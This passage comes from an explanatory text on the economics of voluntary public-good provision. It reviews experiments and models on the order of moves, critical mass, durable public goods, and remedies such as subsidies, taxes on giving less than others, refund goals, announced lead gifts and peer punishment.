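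Second movers were far more tolerant in the best-shot game, where they responded to a first mover who gave nothing by also giving nothing only 11% of the time, even though the payoffs from punishing were exactly the same as before. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that people judge a selfish choice by the alternatives. A first mover who gives nothing when gifts add up has turned down the chance to share the cost, but when only the larger gift counts, there is no good way to share it, so giving nothing seems less unfair.

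### A stronger test with unequal valuations

Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, made the valuations much less equal, so that the predicted totals were far apart. Each player had 17 tokens and earned

payoff = 50(17 − g) + t(68G − G²),

where t measures how much the player values the good. A token kept is worth 50 points. A further token in the pot is worth about t(68 − 2G), so a player acting alone stops when

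t(68 − 2G) = 50, or G = 34 − 25/t.

For the high-value player, t was 1.32, which gives a total of 15. For the low-value player, t was 0.89, which gives a total of 6.

If they choose at the same time, the high-value player gives 15 and the low-value player gives nothing. The same happens if the low-value player moves first, because the high-value player then brings the total up to 15. But if the high-value player moves first, she does better by giving nothing. Her partner then gives 6, and she earns 1,340 points instead of the 1,150 she would earn by giving 15. The predicted total is therefore only 6 when the high-value player moves first, compared with 15 otherwise.

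In a second set of games, the low-value player's t was 0.78, and that player would contribute only enough to bring the total to 2 tokens. A high-value player who moves first would earn only 1,030 points by giving nothing, so she does better to contribute. In these games she should give 15 tokens whatever the order of moves, even when she moves first and her partner can free-ride on her.

The experiment had 192 participants at the University of Nottingham, 32 for each combination of order and valuation. They kept the same role for 15 rounds but changed partners at random. They were paid a penny per point for one round, chosen by lot at the end. The table shows average gifts over all rounds.

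| Order of moves | Predicted gifts (high-value, low-value) | Average gifts | Predicted total | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low-value player's t is 0.89** | | | | |
| At once | 15 and 0 | 10.5 and 3.8 | 15 | 14.3 |
| Low-value player first | 15 and 0 | 9.4 and 4.0 | 15 | 13.3 |
| High-value player first | 0 and 6 | 7.7 and 2.5 | 6 | 10.2 |
| **Low-value player's t is 0.78** | | | | |
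| At once | 15 and 0 | 12.0 and 2.5 | 15 | 14.5 |
| Low-value player first | 15 and 0 | 10.2 and 4.2 | 15 | 14.4 |
| High-value player first | 15 and 0 | 13.1 and 1.0 | 15 | 14.1 |

The totals largely support Varian. With a t of 0.89, pairs gave less when the high-value player moved first than when the low-value player did or when both chose at once. Participants played only within their own set of eight people, with four sets for each order. The average total was below 11 tokens in all four sets where the high-value player moved first and above 11 in the other eight. The 1-token difference between choosing at once and letting the low-value player go first was not significant. With a t of 0.78, the order made no significant difference to the total, also as predicted.

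However, the fall was only about 4 tokens, less than half the 9 that the model predicts. It also came about differently from how the model describes. High-value first movers gave 7.7 tokens, three quarters of the total, instead of giving nothing and free-riding on their partners. Their partners gave 2.5 tokens instead of the predicted 6.

Contributions varied widely around the average of 7.7. In the last five rounds, three of the 16 high-value first movers gave nothing, while another three gave 15 or more on average. Both choices can make sense. A first mover who pays for the whole good earns 1,150 points. Giving nothing earns her more only if her partner gives at least 4 tokens, so she does better to pay if she expects 3 or fewer.

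High-value players did not benefit from moving first. They averaged 1,203 points when they went first, compared with 1,289 when both players chose at once and 1,293 when they went second. According to the model, going first should have raised their earnings from 1,150 to 1,340.

### Why punishing a stingy first mover changes the outcome

Gächter and colleagues call a second mover's gift a punishment if it is below her best response and a reward if it is above. Both leave her with less money than her best response would, but a punishment hurts the first mover and a reward helps.

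| Game | Second movers below their best response | At it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value player first, t of 0.89 | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| High-value player first, t of 0.89 | 9% | 60% | 31% |
| Low-value player first, t of 0.78 | 32% | 41% | 27% |

Punishment was common when a low-value player went first, and the punisher lost far fewer points than the first mover did. If t is 0.89 and the first mover gives nothing, the high-value player's best response is to give 15 tokens. If she gives 12 instead, she loses 15 points and her partner loses 105. If she gives 9, she loses 50 and her partner loses 230.

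This can make giving worthwhile even for a selfish first mover. If he expects his partner to give only 9 tokens when he gives nothing but 12 when he gives 3, he expects to earn 1,325 points by free-riding and 1,405 by giving. Giving 3 brings the total to 15, as the model predicts, but both players contribute. In the experiment, when the low-value player moved first and t was 0.89, about a fifth of pairs reached a total of 15, but the high-value player gave all 15 tokens in only 4% of pairs.

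Some gifts below the best response could be mistakes, especially since small mistakes cost so little. But these low gifts became more common as people gained experience, whereas mistakes usually become rarer with practice. About two thirds of the low gifts followed first gifts of 0 to 2 tokens. The second movers may have wanted to punish the first mover, or may just have been unwilling to give far more than their partner. In either case, the first mover has the same reason to give more.

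When the high-value player went first, the low-value partner often couldn't punish by giving less than her best response. If her t is 0.89, her best response is already zero once the first gift reaches 6 tokens. The low rate of punishment in that game therefore doesn't show that these partners were more forgiving.

With a t of 0.78, the second mover was predicted to free-ride on a high-value first mover, and did. High-value first movers gave 13.1 tokens on average and their partners gave 1.0. The prediction was the same when the low-value player went first, but the average contributions were 10.2 and 4.2. High-value players earned an average of 1,164 points when they went first and 1,321 when they went second, so going first was a disadvantage for them.

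Andreoni and colleagues' explanation of the best-shot game doesn't fit this result, because the high-value first movers and their partners could have shared the cost and ended up with more equal payoffs, as pairs did in the other orders. Gächter and colleagues suggest instead that people are readier to punish than to reward, which other experiments have also found. A low-value player who goes first will share the cost if he fears punishment, but a high-value player who goes first is already paying for the good, so her partner would have to give voluntarily, as a reward.

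Punishing required a smaller sacrifice than rewarding, which may explain part of the difference. In the games with a t of 0.78, a high-value second mover whose partner had given nothing could punish by giving 12 tokens instead of 15, losing 15 points and taking 100 from the partner. A low-value second mover who rewarded a partner's gift of 15 tokens by giving 3 would have lost 70 points and brought the partner 130. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would still prefer to punish if both actions required the same sacrifice.

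### When players choose their own place in the order

The order of moves that lowers total contributions harms a group only if players move in that order. In most real cases nobody assigns the order, and the high-value players in Nottingham gained nothing by going first.

In *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) let players decide when to contribute in Varian's game. Under both sets of timing rules they tested, players tended to delay and avoided the order in which a high-value player commits to a small contribution first. If both players wait, they choose at the same time, which gives the larger predicted total.

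Selfish players could reach the same outcome for the opposite reason. *The Role of Endogenous Timing in Public Goods Provision* (Basso, Jara-Moroni and Zúñiga-Leyton, 2025) models players who announce when they will move before deciding how much to give. Nobody wants to follow, because the leader would free-ride, so both rush to move and choose the same moment. Players in the laboratory, by contrast, hold back because they don't want to go first.

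Differences in income can affect who wants to give first. Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka (2018), in *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, analysed pairs in which money kept also has diminishing value. In their model, both partners want to lead when their incomes are similar, so they give at the same time. In their experiment, participants with relatively low incomes preferred to lead and those with relatively high incomes preferred to follow, so narrowing the income gap didn't reliably lead partners to give at the same time. The model was better at predicting how much people gave than when they gave it.

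## Do early contributions encourage or discourage later ones as the good builds up?

In the running example, if selfish players look ahead, the last to arrive contributes all 16 tokens. If they consider only what the pot already holds, the first to arrive contributes all 16 instead, and the others have no reason to add anything.

Real people seem to fall between these two predictions. In one of the Nottingham games, high-value first movers gave about half what short-sighted players would have given, while players who looked ahead would have given nothing.

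The short-sighted rule is the basis of critical mass theory, which Oliver and colleagues proposed in 1985. They assume that people decide in turn, know how much others have already given, and give if they would immediately gain more from their own gift than they give up. The critical mass is the small part of a group that gives a lot while most give little or nothing. These people supply some of the good when returns diminish, and everyone else free-rides, but when returns increase, they make the early, low-return contributions that make giving worthwhile for others.

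### When early contributions draw in others

In the poor neighbourhood described earlier, the first forty calls about a pothole raise the chance of repair only to .1, but the next twenty raise it to .9. Suppose a repair is worth $20 to each of sixty households and a call costs 50 cents. The first forty calls are worth an average of 5 cents each to the caller, and the last twenty an average of 80 cents. The last twenty calls are worth making, but only after forty households have called at a loss. If all the households are alike, nobody calls, even though sixty calls would cost $30 altogether and be worth $18 to each household.

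Collective action with increasing returns tends either never to start or to keep growing once it does. Oliver and colleagues believe that most opportunities for collective action have high start-up costs and fail, while most of the contributions people make go to goods with diminishing returns. They give examples of both but no data on how common each is.

Looking ahead can help a group get started if returns increase. In another of their examples, a city plans to close a school, which would lower the value of 1,000 homes by an average of $20,000 each. Spending $100,000 on a lawyer would be certain to save the school, but the first $10,000 would raise the chance by only .0156. A homeowner called Jones, who stands to lose $30,000, would get back an expected $468 from giving $10,000. But if he knew that his gift would lead others to give the remaining $90,000, he could expect to come out $20,000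 ahead. An agreement to refund everyone unless all members pay would have the same effect.

With diminishing returns, by contrast, looking ahead gives people a reason to hold back.

### Why it matters who gives first

Suppose Ann, who values the good 5% more than the other three players, has only 10 tokens. If she arrives first, she gives all 10, the next player adds 6, and giving stops at 16. If she arrives later, someone else has already given 16, and she adds 3 to bring the total to 19. Only Ann is willing to give beyond 16, so the total is larger if she still has tokens when it reaches that point.

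The total contributed to a good with diminishing returns depends on the order in which people give, which Oliver and colleagues call an order effect. The total is largest when the least interested people give first and the most interested give last. In simulations with 1,000 people, the opposite order reduced it by as much as 20% to 30%. The simulated people had ten chances to give, but by the time only the most interested were still willing, those people had already spent much of their money.

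This problem might arise in a sociology department whose members use their research grants to buy software for a shared computer. Everyone needs a word processor, but only the heavy users would pay for specialized programs. The heavy users are likely to buy the word processor first, which leaves them less money for specialized programs, and the others then spend their grants on something else.

The total is also largest in Varian's model when the person who values the good most goes last, but for the opposite reason. A first mover who looks ahead gives too little because she knows that someone else will pay. A short-sighted first mover instead spends her money on things that others would have bought.

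The order effect depends on money being scarce. If Ann has her usual 20 tokens, short-sighted players reach a total of 19 no matter when she arrives. Oliver (1993) notes in *Formal Models of Collective Action* that the 1985 article did not assess how sensitive its results were to the numbers chosen. The 20% to 30% therefore illustrates how large the effect can be and is not an estimate for real groups. In the same simulations, the distribution of money mattered far more than the order. Contributions were two to three times as large when the people who cared most also had the most money as when everyone had the same amount.

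### When many would pay for the first step and nobody for the second

If returns diminish very quickly, the order of contributions doesn't matter, because almost everyone is willing to pay at the start and nobody is willing later. Suppose the school board is eager to keep the neighbourhood's support, so that spending $10,000 on a lawyer gives a .9 chance of saving the school, and another $10,000 raises the chance only to .92. The homeowners' potential losses average $20,000 but vary widely, with a standard deviation of $27,000.

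| Step | Added chance of saving the school | Potential loss above which a homeowner gains by giving | Homeowners willing to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10,000 | .90 | $11,111 | About 630 of 1,000 |
| Second $10,000 | .02 | $500,000 | None |

Even if each of the 630 could spare only $100, together they could raise $63,000, over six times the cost of the first step. Oliver and colleagues call the unused $53,000 a surplus. None of it would go towards the second step, although a further .02 chance is worth $400,000 to the whole neighbourhood.

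When there is a surplus, the willing homeowners are in much the same position as players in the volunteer's dilemma, and each may wait for somebody else to contribute. Oliver and colleagues expected the large number of willing people to outweigh this reluctance, as it did in the later experiment in Amsterdam and Valencia.

The theory does not determine who contributes. It may be whoever faces the decision first, or the person with the most at stake, whom everyone else expects to act. Groups also take turns, as neighbours do on a residents' board or academics do as head of department.

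A 1984 survey study by Oliver found that active members of neighbourhood organizations were less likely than token members to believe that their neighbours would act on a local problem. This fits the idea that people contribute when they think nobody else will, but the active members may also have become pessimistic after seeing how little their neighbours did.

Few people say they are leaving the work to others. Oliver describes a study by Walsh and Warland of people who had an opinion about restarting the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor but had not joined a group campaigning on it. Most criticized the groups or said they lacked time or had not been asked to join. People may not like to admit to free-riding, but some of these answers suggest obstacles that a model based on costs and benefits leaves out.

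### S-shaped returns over time

When returns first increase and then diminish, different people contribute at different stages. Early gifts achieve little, so only the most interested people are willing to give. If they give enough that each further gift makes a large difference, less interested people join in. The less interested stop giving once returns diminish. The most interested would still be willing to give, but they have spent their money getting the good started. Oliver and colleagues therefore expect contributions to level off well below the maximum.

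Early contributions encourage people to contribute, but past a certain point further contributions discourage them. In a campaign for an unknown political candidate, for example, early supporters can attract others, but once victory looks certain, people have less reason to help.

### Criticisms and replies

In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (2001), Oliver and Marwell reviewed how other researchers had used the theory. They found 223 citations in journals and judged about two thirds of them to be passing references. Many of those who cited it took "critical mass" to mean a tipping point after which everyone joins in, which describes only the case of increasing returns.

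Some critics reached different conclusions because they assumed that people must give everything or nothing. In the running example, a player with 40 tokens who can choose any amount gives 16. If she has to give all 40 or nothing, she gives nothing, because her benefit from giving 40 would be only 37.5. Under the same rule, a player with 20 tokens would give all 20, for a benefit of about 21.9, so the richer player gives less. Oliver and Marwell accept that all-or-nothing giving suits movements whose recruits must hand over all their possessions, and that the rich may well avoid such movements, but they think most organizations allow partial contributions.

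Michael Macy questioned the assumption that people calculate what their contribution will achieve. In Macy's models, people repeat whatever has worked for them before, and chance affects what they do. Oliver and Marwell reply that models based on calculation and models based on learning often lead to similar results, but they agree that adding chance was an improvement.

Susanne Lohmann used data on the 1989–91 Leipzig protests to challenge the idea that the most committed people matter most at the start. She argued that protest grows faster when moderates take part early, because their presence shows others how widespread discontent is. Oliver and Marwell welcomed the use of real data but noted that Lohmann did not test the model directly. Her argument also concerns actions that encourage further action, so it has little bearing on the theory's account of diminishing returns.

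Oliver and Marwell concede that there is little evidence for the details of their models, but they still maintain that the shape of returns matters and that small groups are often at the core of collective action. They are less confident about how the first participants bring in others. Research had found little support for the idea that this happens through formal agreements to act together, and pointed more towards people watching and influencing one another.

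### Evidence from online communities

Online communities record who contributed what and when, so they are convenient for studying how contributions build up. Solomon and Wash (2014), in *Critical Mass of What?*, examined 1,069 WikiProjects, which are groups of Wikipedia volunteers who work together on a topic or task. They counted every edit to each project's own pages during its first five years, as well as the new editors each week.

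Editing sped up in 72% of projects, while new editors joined more slowly in 62%. More than a third of projects showed both patterns, which suggests that existing members were becoming more active.

Projects also grew more when their early edits came from more people. According to the fitted model, a project with 100 edits by 25 people in its first year would have 992 edits after five years, while one with 100 edits by 50 people would have 1,520. The project on astronomical objects had 111 edits by 17 people in its first year and 592 edits after five years. The astrology project also had 111 edits in its first year, but by 54 people, and it had 2,242 edits after five years.

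By contrast, more early edits by the most active members were associated with slightly fewer total edits after five years, even though the totals include those early edits. Solomon and Wash suggest that newcomers may free-ride when they see a few people doing all the work. They also acknowledge that the most active members of a failing project may work harder to save it. A popular topic could also attract many early editors and many later edits without the early editors causing the later edits.

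Another problem is that Solomon and Wash estimate the shape of returns from growth in the number of edits, not in their value. Edits can come faster while each one adds less than the last. The results therefore show which early contributions are associated with later ones, but not whether returns were increasing or diminishing.

Solomon and Wash point out a similar weakness in a study of chat channels by Raban, Moldovan and Jones (2010). The study treated returns as increasing if the number of messages per person rose over time, and found that such channels lasted longer. But the number of messages measures how much people contribute, not what their contributions are worth.

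An earlier experiment by Solomon and Wash provides more direct evidence that existing contributions can discourage new ones. People added more to a blank wiki page than to one that already had some content.

### When the good lasts and players look ahead

Many public goods, such as parks and museum collections, last for years, and people benefit from them each year while deciding whether to add to them. Unlike a gift in a game played once, a gift to such a good leaves a larger stock next year, so others then have less reason to give, and the donor can foresee this.

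Fershtman and Nitzan showed in 1991 that when early contributions discourage later ones, a group can end up with a smaller stock than one person would build up alone. *The Free Rider Problem: a Dynamic Analysis*, a 2012 working paper by Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, describes this result and its limits. Fershtman and Nitzan considered only equilibria in which contributions change in proportion to the stock. Wirl found in 1996 that the game can have other equilibria, and that the one Fershtman and Nitzan studied is the worst for the players.

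A game that Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey later used in the laboratory makes the effect easy to calculate. In each period, a player earns

tokens kept + 4√g,

where g is the stock built up so far. The stock does not wear out, and after each period there is a 75% chance that the game continues. At a stock of g, one more token brings each player 2/√g per period. The game lasts four periods on average, so a token that stays in the stock returns 8/√g in total. A player on her own stops adding when this equals 1, at a stock of 64. For a group of three, a token returns three times as much, and the efficient stock is 576.

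Now suppose that players can also withdraw tokens, and that they always bring the stock back to its usual level. If one player adds an extra token, the group takes it out again in the next period and shares it equally. In a group of n players, she gets back 1/n of a token, with a 75% chance that there is a next period at all. She therefore stops adding when

2/√g + 0.75/n = 1.

The solution is a stock of about 7 for three players and between 5 and 6 for five players. A lone player would get the whole token back, so her solution is still 64. Sharing the good with two others reduces the stock by almost 90%.

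If nobody can withdraw tokens, an extra contribution stays in the stock, and selfish players gradually build the stock up towards 64, whatever the size of the group. If withdrawals are allowed, the equilibrium stock never rises high enough for anyone to take tokens out. The option to withdraw still matters, since players keep the stock low because they expect others to withdraw anything more that they add.

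Players can do better when the good slowly wears out. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2014), in *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments*, prove that when contributions can't be taken back, the best equilibrium approaches the efficient stock as players become more patient. A larger stock needs more upkeep, and in this equilibrium all the players share that cost, so someone who adds to the stock pays only part of the cost of maintaining her contribution.

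All these predictions assume that players respond only to the size of the stock. If they also respond to one another's past behaviour, the comparison can reverse. Patient players who can withdraw tokens can threaten to run the stock down if anyone gives too little, and this threat can sustain the efficient stock. Without withdrawals the threat is weaker, because the worst players can do is stop giving.

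### A laboratory test with a lasting stock

Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, tested these opposing predictions with 129 students at Caltech and Columbia. Each student received 20 tokens per period in groups of three and 16 in groups of five. Half of the sessions allowed withdrawals. The students played ten games, starting each with a new group and an empty stock, and a die roll after each period determined whether the game continued.

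The table shows the stock after about ten periods. The prediction is for selfish players who respond only to the stock.

| Withdrawals | Group size | Predicted stock | Median stock | Efficient stock by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 3 | 7 | 16 | 576 |
| Allowed | 5 | 6 | 26 | 800 |
| Not allowed | 3 | 44 | 306 | 576 |
| Not allowed | 5 | 42 | 350 | 800 |

Stocks were much larger when students could not withdraw tokens. In groups of three that allowed withdrawals, threats could have sustained a stock of 520, but the median was 16. Each median with withdrawals comes from 17 or fewer observations because few games lasted ten periods, but the difference between stocks with and without withdrawals was significant in every period.

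Some of this difference is automatic, because taking tokens out lowers the stock. Where the rules allowed withdrawals, they made up 28% of decisions in groups of three and 36% in groups of five. But stocks were already lower in the first period, when there was nothing to withdraw, so students also gave less because of what might happen later, as the theory predicts.

Because returns diminish, the groups without withdrawals came closer to the best outcome than the size of their stock suggests. A stock of 306 brings each player 70 tokens per period, nearly three quarters of the 96 tokens from a stock of 576, while a stock of 16 brings only 16 tokens.

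When gifts are permanent, people give much more than the theory predicts. The stock passed 64 by the end of the second period. Selfish players would have given nothing after that, but the students kept giving. Mistakes could explain some of this, because nobody could give less than zero or take back a mistaken gift. But mistakes are unlikely to be the main reason, because stocks were higher in the last five games than in the first five, even though students had more practice by then.

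Many students responded to what others had recently given. Battaglini and colleagues classified 79% of students in the games without withdrawals as conditional cooperators, but only 27% in the games with withdrawals, a difference they could not explain. A larger stock by itself usually went with smaller gifts. Early gifts therefore discouraged later ones by adding to the stock, but encouraged them by setting an example.

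To test how much the chance to influence later behaviour mattered, Battaglini and colleagues also ran a one-period version that allowed withdrawals. Selfish players had the same incentives as in the full game, because a payment replaced what they would have earned in later periods. Students in groups of three who started from an empty stock gave an average of 6.5 tokens in the one-period version and 9.5 in the full game. With starting stocks of 5 to 20 tokens, the two versions did not differ significantly. At a stock of 35, students in groups of three withdrew an average of 7.5 tokens in the one-period version but added 4.2 in the full game. But few groups built up that much, and those that did were probably unusually cooperative.

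## What raises provision when returns diminish?

In the linear game, every extra token contributed raises the group's payoff, so anything that makes people give more is an improvement unless it costs too much to run. With diminishing returns, a remedy can push contributions past the efficient total, which is only 64 of the 80 tokens in the running example.

Players also need more encouragement to give each further token as the total rises. The seventeenth token returns 0.99 to the player who gives it, so even a selfish player needs almost no encouragement. The sixty-fourth returns only 0.26, so something else has to make up the other 0.74. But these last tokens also add the least to the group's earnings, so a remedy that raises contributions halfway to the efficient total brings most of the benefit.

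### How large a subsidy is needed?

Suppose a sponsor refunds a share s of every gift. A token then costs its giver 1 − s, so selfish players give until v′(G) = 1 − s, which means

G = 16 + 64s.

A subsidy of 75% therefore brings the total to the efficient 64. A sponsor who adds three tokens to the pot for each token given has the same effect, because the giver again pays a quarter of what the pot receives. The last column of the table assumes that the players fund the subsidy themselves through an equal tax.

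| Subsidy | Total in the pot | Cost to the givers after the refund | Payoff of each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 16 | 34 |
| 25% | 32 | 24 | 44 |
| 50% | 48 | 24 | 50 |
| 75% | 64 | 16 | 52 |
| 90% | 73.6 | 7.4 | 51.3 |

A 25% subsidy brings more than half of the possible gain, and raising it from 50% to 75% adds only 2 tokens per player. A sponsor who wants donors to spend more of their own money would choose a smaller subsidy than one who wants the best outcome for the group. At 75%, donors spend no more than they did without a subsidy, and the sponsor pays for the whole increase.

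In the linear game with a return of 0.5, a subsidy below 50% would have no effect on selfish players, and any subsidy above 50% would make them give everything, which is the efficient amount.

If n people value the good equally, the right subsidy is (n − 1)/n, so an organiser only has to count them. If their valuations differ, the organiser has to know how much each person values the good. For example, if Ann valued the good twice as much as each of the other three players, a 75% subsidy would lead her to raise the total to 72, above the efficient total of about 67. The right rates would be 60% for Ann and 80% for the others.

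### When players subsidise one another

Varian showed that players can also have a selfish reason to pay the subsidy themselves. Suppose Ben and Carla are the only players, value the good equally, have 30 tokens each and give 8 each. If Ben offers to refund 1% of what Carla gives, she becomes willing to give 16.6 tokens even if he gives nothing. Ben can then stop giving, which saves him 8 tokens, and the refund costs him 0.17.

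Carla has the same reason to subsidise Ben. Each keeps raising the offer until subsidising the other's gifts costs as much per token as giving directly. In equilibrium each refunds half of what the other gives, and the total is 48, which is efficient for two people. In a larger group, everyone would rather somebody else paid the subsidies. Varian solves this by having each player set the rate at which a second player must subsidise a third.

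Promises to match gifts work similarly. Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, predicts that matching leads to efficient provision without coercion if people are identical and fully informed. In the running example, suppose each player promises to add one token for every token another player gives unprompted. Each unprompted token then puts four in the pot, so players keep giving until the total is 64. If each gives 4 tokens unprompted, each also owes 12 in matching gifts, for a total of 16 per player.

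In Guttman's later experiment, people gave more when others did. This only partly supports the prediction, because people can respond to one another's contributions without reaching the efficient total.

### Taxing those who give less than the others

In 1996, Josef Falkinger proposed taxing people who give less than the average of the others and paying the money to those who give more. The payments always balance, so the scheme needs no outside funds.

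In the running example, the right rate is 75% of the difference. A player who gives g while the other three give an average of a pays a total of

g + 0.75(a − g).

Since a is (G − g)/3, this equals G/4. Each player therefore pays a quarter of the total, however much of it she contributes herself. If the other three give 20 tokens each and she gives nothing, she pays 15 in tax and each of the others pays 15 on net. Because she can't gain from free-riding, she cares only about the total and wants it to be 64.

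Falkinger, Fehr and Gaechter, in *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods*, found that the scheme immediately brought large gains in efficiency in many settings. The Nash equilibrium also predicted behaviour rather well once the scheme was in place. In one of their games, each member of a group of four had 50 points. The scheme raised the equilibrium contribution from 10 points to 30, still below the efficient contribution of 40.

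*Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment* (Bracht, Figuières and Ratto, 2004) compared this scheme with a version of Varian's subsidies. The 84 participants played in fixed pairs, first for 20 rounds without either mechanism and then for 20 rounds with one of them. Each player had 50 points per round. Without a mechanism, selfish players would give 20 points per pair, and the efficient total was 40.

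| Mechanism | Predicted total | Last five rounds without it | First five rounds with it | Last five rounds with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax at a rate of 1/3 | 30 | 25.1 | 38.4 | 29.0 |
| Tax at a rate of 9/19 | 38 | 23.0 | 52.2 | 39.0 |
| Subsidies chosen by the players | 40 | 24.4 | 37.1 | 31.7 |

The higher tax rate made pairs give too much at first, and their average stayed above 40 for 15 rounds. If partners gave equal amounts, each would earn 141.4 points at the old total of 23, 145 at the efficient total, and 143.2 at a total of 52. The excess would thus have wiped out about half of their possible gain. By the last five rounds, though, pairs were close to both the prediction and the efficient total.

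When players chose the subsidies, giving did not approach the predicted level, and it was significantly higher than without subsidies only in the last five rounds. Participants found this version harder to understand because they had to choose a subsidy and then a gift. Subsidies had worked better in a simpler game. When Andreoni and Varian added them to a prisoner's dilemma in 1999, cooperation rose from a third to two thirds.

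In the games with 50 points, returns diminished on the money people kept but not on the public good. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people give more when giving costs them less, but weaker evidence about what happens when other people's gifts make one's own less useful.

### Setting a goal and refunding gifts if the group misses it

*VCM or PPM?* (Rondeau, Poe and Schulze, 2005) describes goals and open-ended appeals as the two methods fundraisers use most. When a fundraiser promises to return all gifts unless the total reaches a goal, even a small shortfall leaves donors with none of the good.

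Suppose the goal in the running example is 64 tokens and each player expects the others to pledge 16 each. A player who also pledges 16 ends with 52, while one who pledges less ends with 20, because the goal fails and everyone gets their tokens back. Even a selfish player therefore pledges 16. The group could still miss the goal if nobody expected the others to pledge, but the refund ensures that players who pledge lose nothing if it does.

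The same reasoning applies to goals that are too high. Players would also meet a goal of 80, which leaves them with 50 each, because they would otherwise end up with only 20. If each player had 50 tokens, they would accept any goal up to nearly 200, at which each pays almost 50 tokens for a benefit of 50. A fundraiser who wants to raise as much money as possible can therefore take nearly everything that donors gain from the good.

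Menietti, Morelli and Vesterlund proved in 2012 that a fundraiser would set the goal inefficiently high, and tested whether people would meet such a goal. Pairs played a game with an equilibrium gift of 3 and an efficient gift of 7. As predicted, the high goal raised contributions above the efficient level. This result depends on donors believing that the fundraiser will return their money if contributions fall short, but a charity that just misses its goal has good reason to spend the money anyway.

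Menietti tested goals separately in a game where the public good had diminishing returns and players were uncertain whether it would be provided. Announcing a goal increased donations. When the goal also reduced the uncertainty, donations did not rise further, but more pairs settled on equal gifts and average earnings were higher.

### Announcing a first gift

In the running example, a first gift of up to 16 tokens only replaces later gifts. A first gift can draw in further gifts only if the good has increasing returns at the start.

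Andreoni showed in 1998 that a fixed cost can keep people from giving to a public good, and that announcing an initial gift can overcome this. Suppose the pot pays nothing until it holds 24 tokens and then pays v(G) as before. No player can reach 24 alone, so if each expects the others to give nothing, nobody gives. But after an announced gift of 4, another player would gain by giving the missing 20, because that player would receive 25.5 in return.

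Bracha and colleagues tested this with pairs of players who were rematched every round and fixed costs of 0, 6 or 8 units. Once a pair's gifts covered the fixed cost, every unit given earned each partner 50 cents. A player's first three units cost 40 cents each, the next four 70 cents each, and any beyond that $1.10 each. Without a fixed cost, selfish players would give 3 units each, while the efficient gift was 7 units each.

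| Fixed cost | Average gift, first gift secret | Average gift, first gift announced | Pairs that covered the fixed cost | Effect of the announcement on earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 3.5 | – | – |
| 6 | 4.1 | 3.2 | Over 80% either way | −$0.25 |
| 8 | Similar to announced | Similar to secret | 40% secret, 76% announced | +$1.18 |

With a fixed cost of 8, people gave nothing a third of the time when they could not see their partner's gift. Announcing the first gift nearly doubled the share of pairs that covered the cost. Average giving stayed about the same, but earnings rose by 27% because fewer gifts were wasted.

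With a fixed cost of 6, many people who did not know their partner's gift gave enough to cover the cost alone. This is a selfish player's best choice if she thinks her partner has a 40% to 80% chance of giving nothing and will otherwise give 3. When the partner's gift was announced, people no longer needed to insure against a partner who gave nothing, and gifts fell almost to the selfish level. Gifts without the announcement had been above the equilibrium but still well below the efficient 7, so the fall made people worse off.

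The first giver can also leave too much for the second to give. With a fixed cost of 6, selfish players would give 1 and 5 units, but when the first gift was 1, the second giver refused to cover the rest about 40% of the time. Bracha and colleagues suggest that such concerns about fairness may explain why fundraising guides recommend a lead gift of at least 10% or 20% of the goal.

Large first gifts also raise contributions outside the laboratory. List and Lucking-Reiley asked people to help buy $3,000 computers and found contributions six times as large when 67% of the money was already in place as when 10% was. Bracha and colleagues note that this fits Andreoni's theory, but donors may also have taken the large first gift as a sign that the project was good.

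### Punishing people who give too little

In the linear game, letting players punish one another by paying to reduce each other's earnings reliably raises giving. With diminishing returns, players have less reason to punish as total giving approaches the efficient level. If one player in the running example gives 15 tokens while the others give 16, each of the others loses only 0.26, whereas a missing token in the linear game costs each of them 0.5 whatever the total.

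Cason and Gangadharan (2014), in *Promoting cooperation in nonlinear social dilemmas through peer punishment*, compared a linear public goods game with two nonlinear games: a public goods game with kinks in the cost of giving and a game about sharing a common resource. Punishment increased cooperation in both nonlinear games, but the effect was weaker and took longer to appear than in the linear game. They think this is because the best choice for the group was harder to identify.

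A replication at the University of Massachusetts Amherst used a public good with a concave benefit. Students played 15 rounds in fixed groups of four, with 50 tokens each per round. The equilibrium gift was 10 tokens and the efficient gift was 25. The chance to punish raised the average gift from 17.2 to 20.8 tokens, but average earnings fell from $20.64 to $19.01 because punishing and being punished cost each student about $2.18, more than the roughly 55 cents gained from larger gifts.

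Complexity is a less convincing explanation for this result, because the students had a table of group earnings and had all given exactly 25 tokens in a practice round. The loss may not be due to diminishing returns either. In linear games, the cost of punishment also tends to cancel out the gains at first, and punishment works better in groups that stay together longer.

Discussion may be a cheaper way to raise provision than punishment. In an earlier experiment on a common resource with nonlinear payoffs, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (2013), Cason and Gangadharan found that punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield from the resource. Non-binding discussion and informal agreements were much more effective, and groups that used them did not need punishment as well. When returns diminish, a group has to agree on how much is enough and who will give it,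 and discussion can help with both.

### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | What the organiser must know | Who pays | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy or match from a sponsor | The number of people, or each person's valuation if these differ | The sponsor or taxpayers, as well as the givers | No test above with an efficient level below full contribution |
| Tax on giving less than the others | The number of people, as long as everyone gives something | Everyone, with those who give less compensating those who give more | Large, quick effects in two sets of experiments |
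| Subsidies chosen by the players | Nothing, but players need to know one another's valuations | The players | A small, late effect in one public goods experiment |
| Goal with refunds | The benefit curve, to avoid too high a goal | The givers, if they reach the goal | Raised gifts in pairs, even above the efficient level |
| Announced first gift | The fixed cost | The first giver and those who follow | Helped pairs when the fixed cost was high |
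| Punishment by other members | Nothing, but members need to see one another's gifts | Those who punish and those they punish | Raised gifts, but lowered earnings with a concave benefit |

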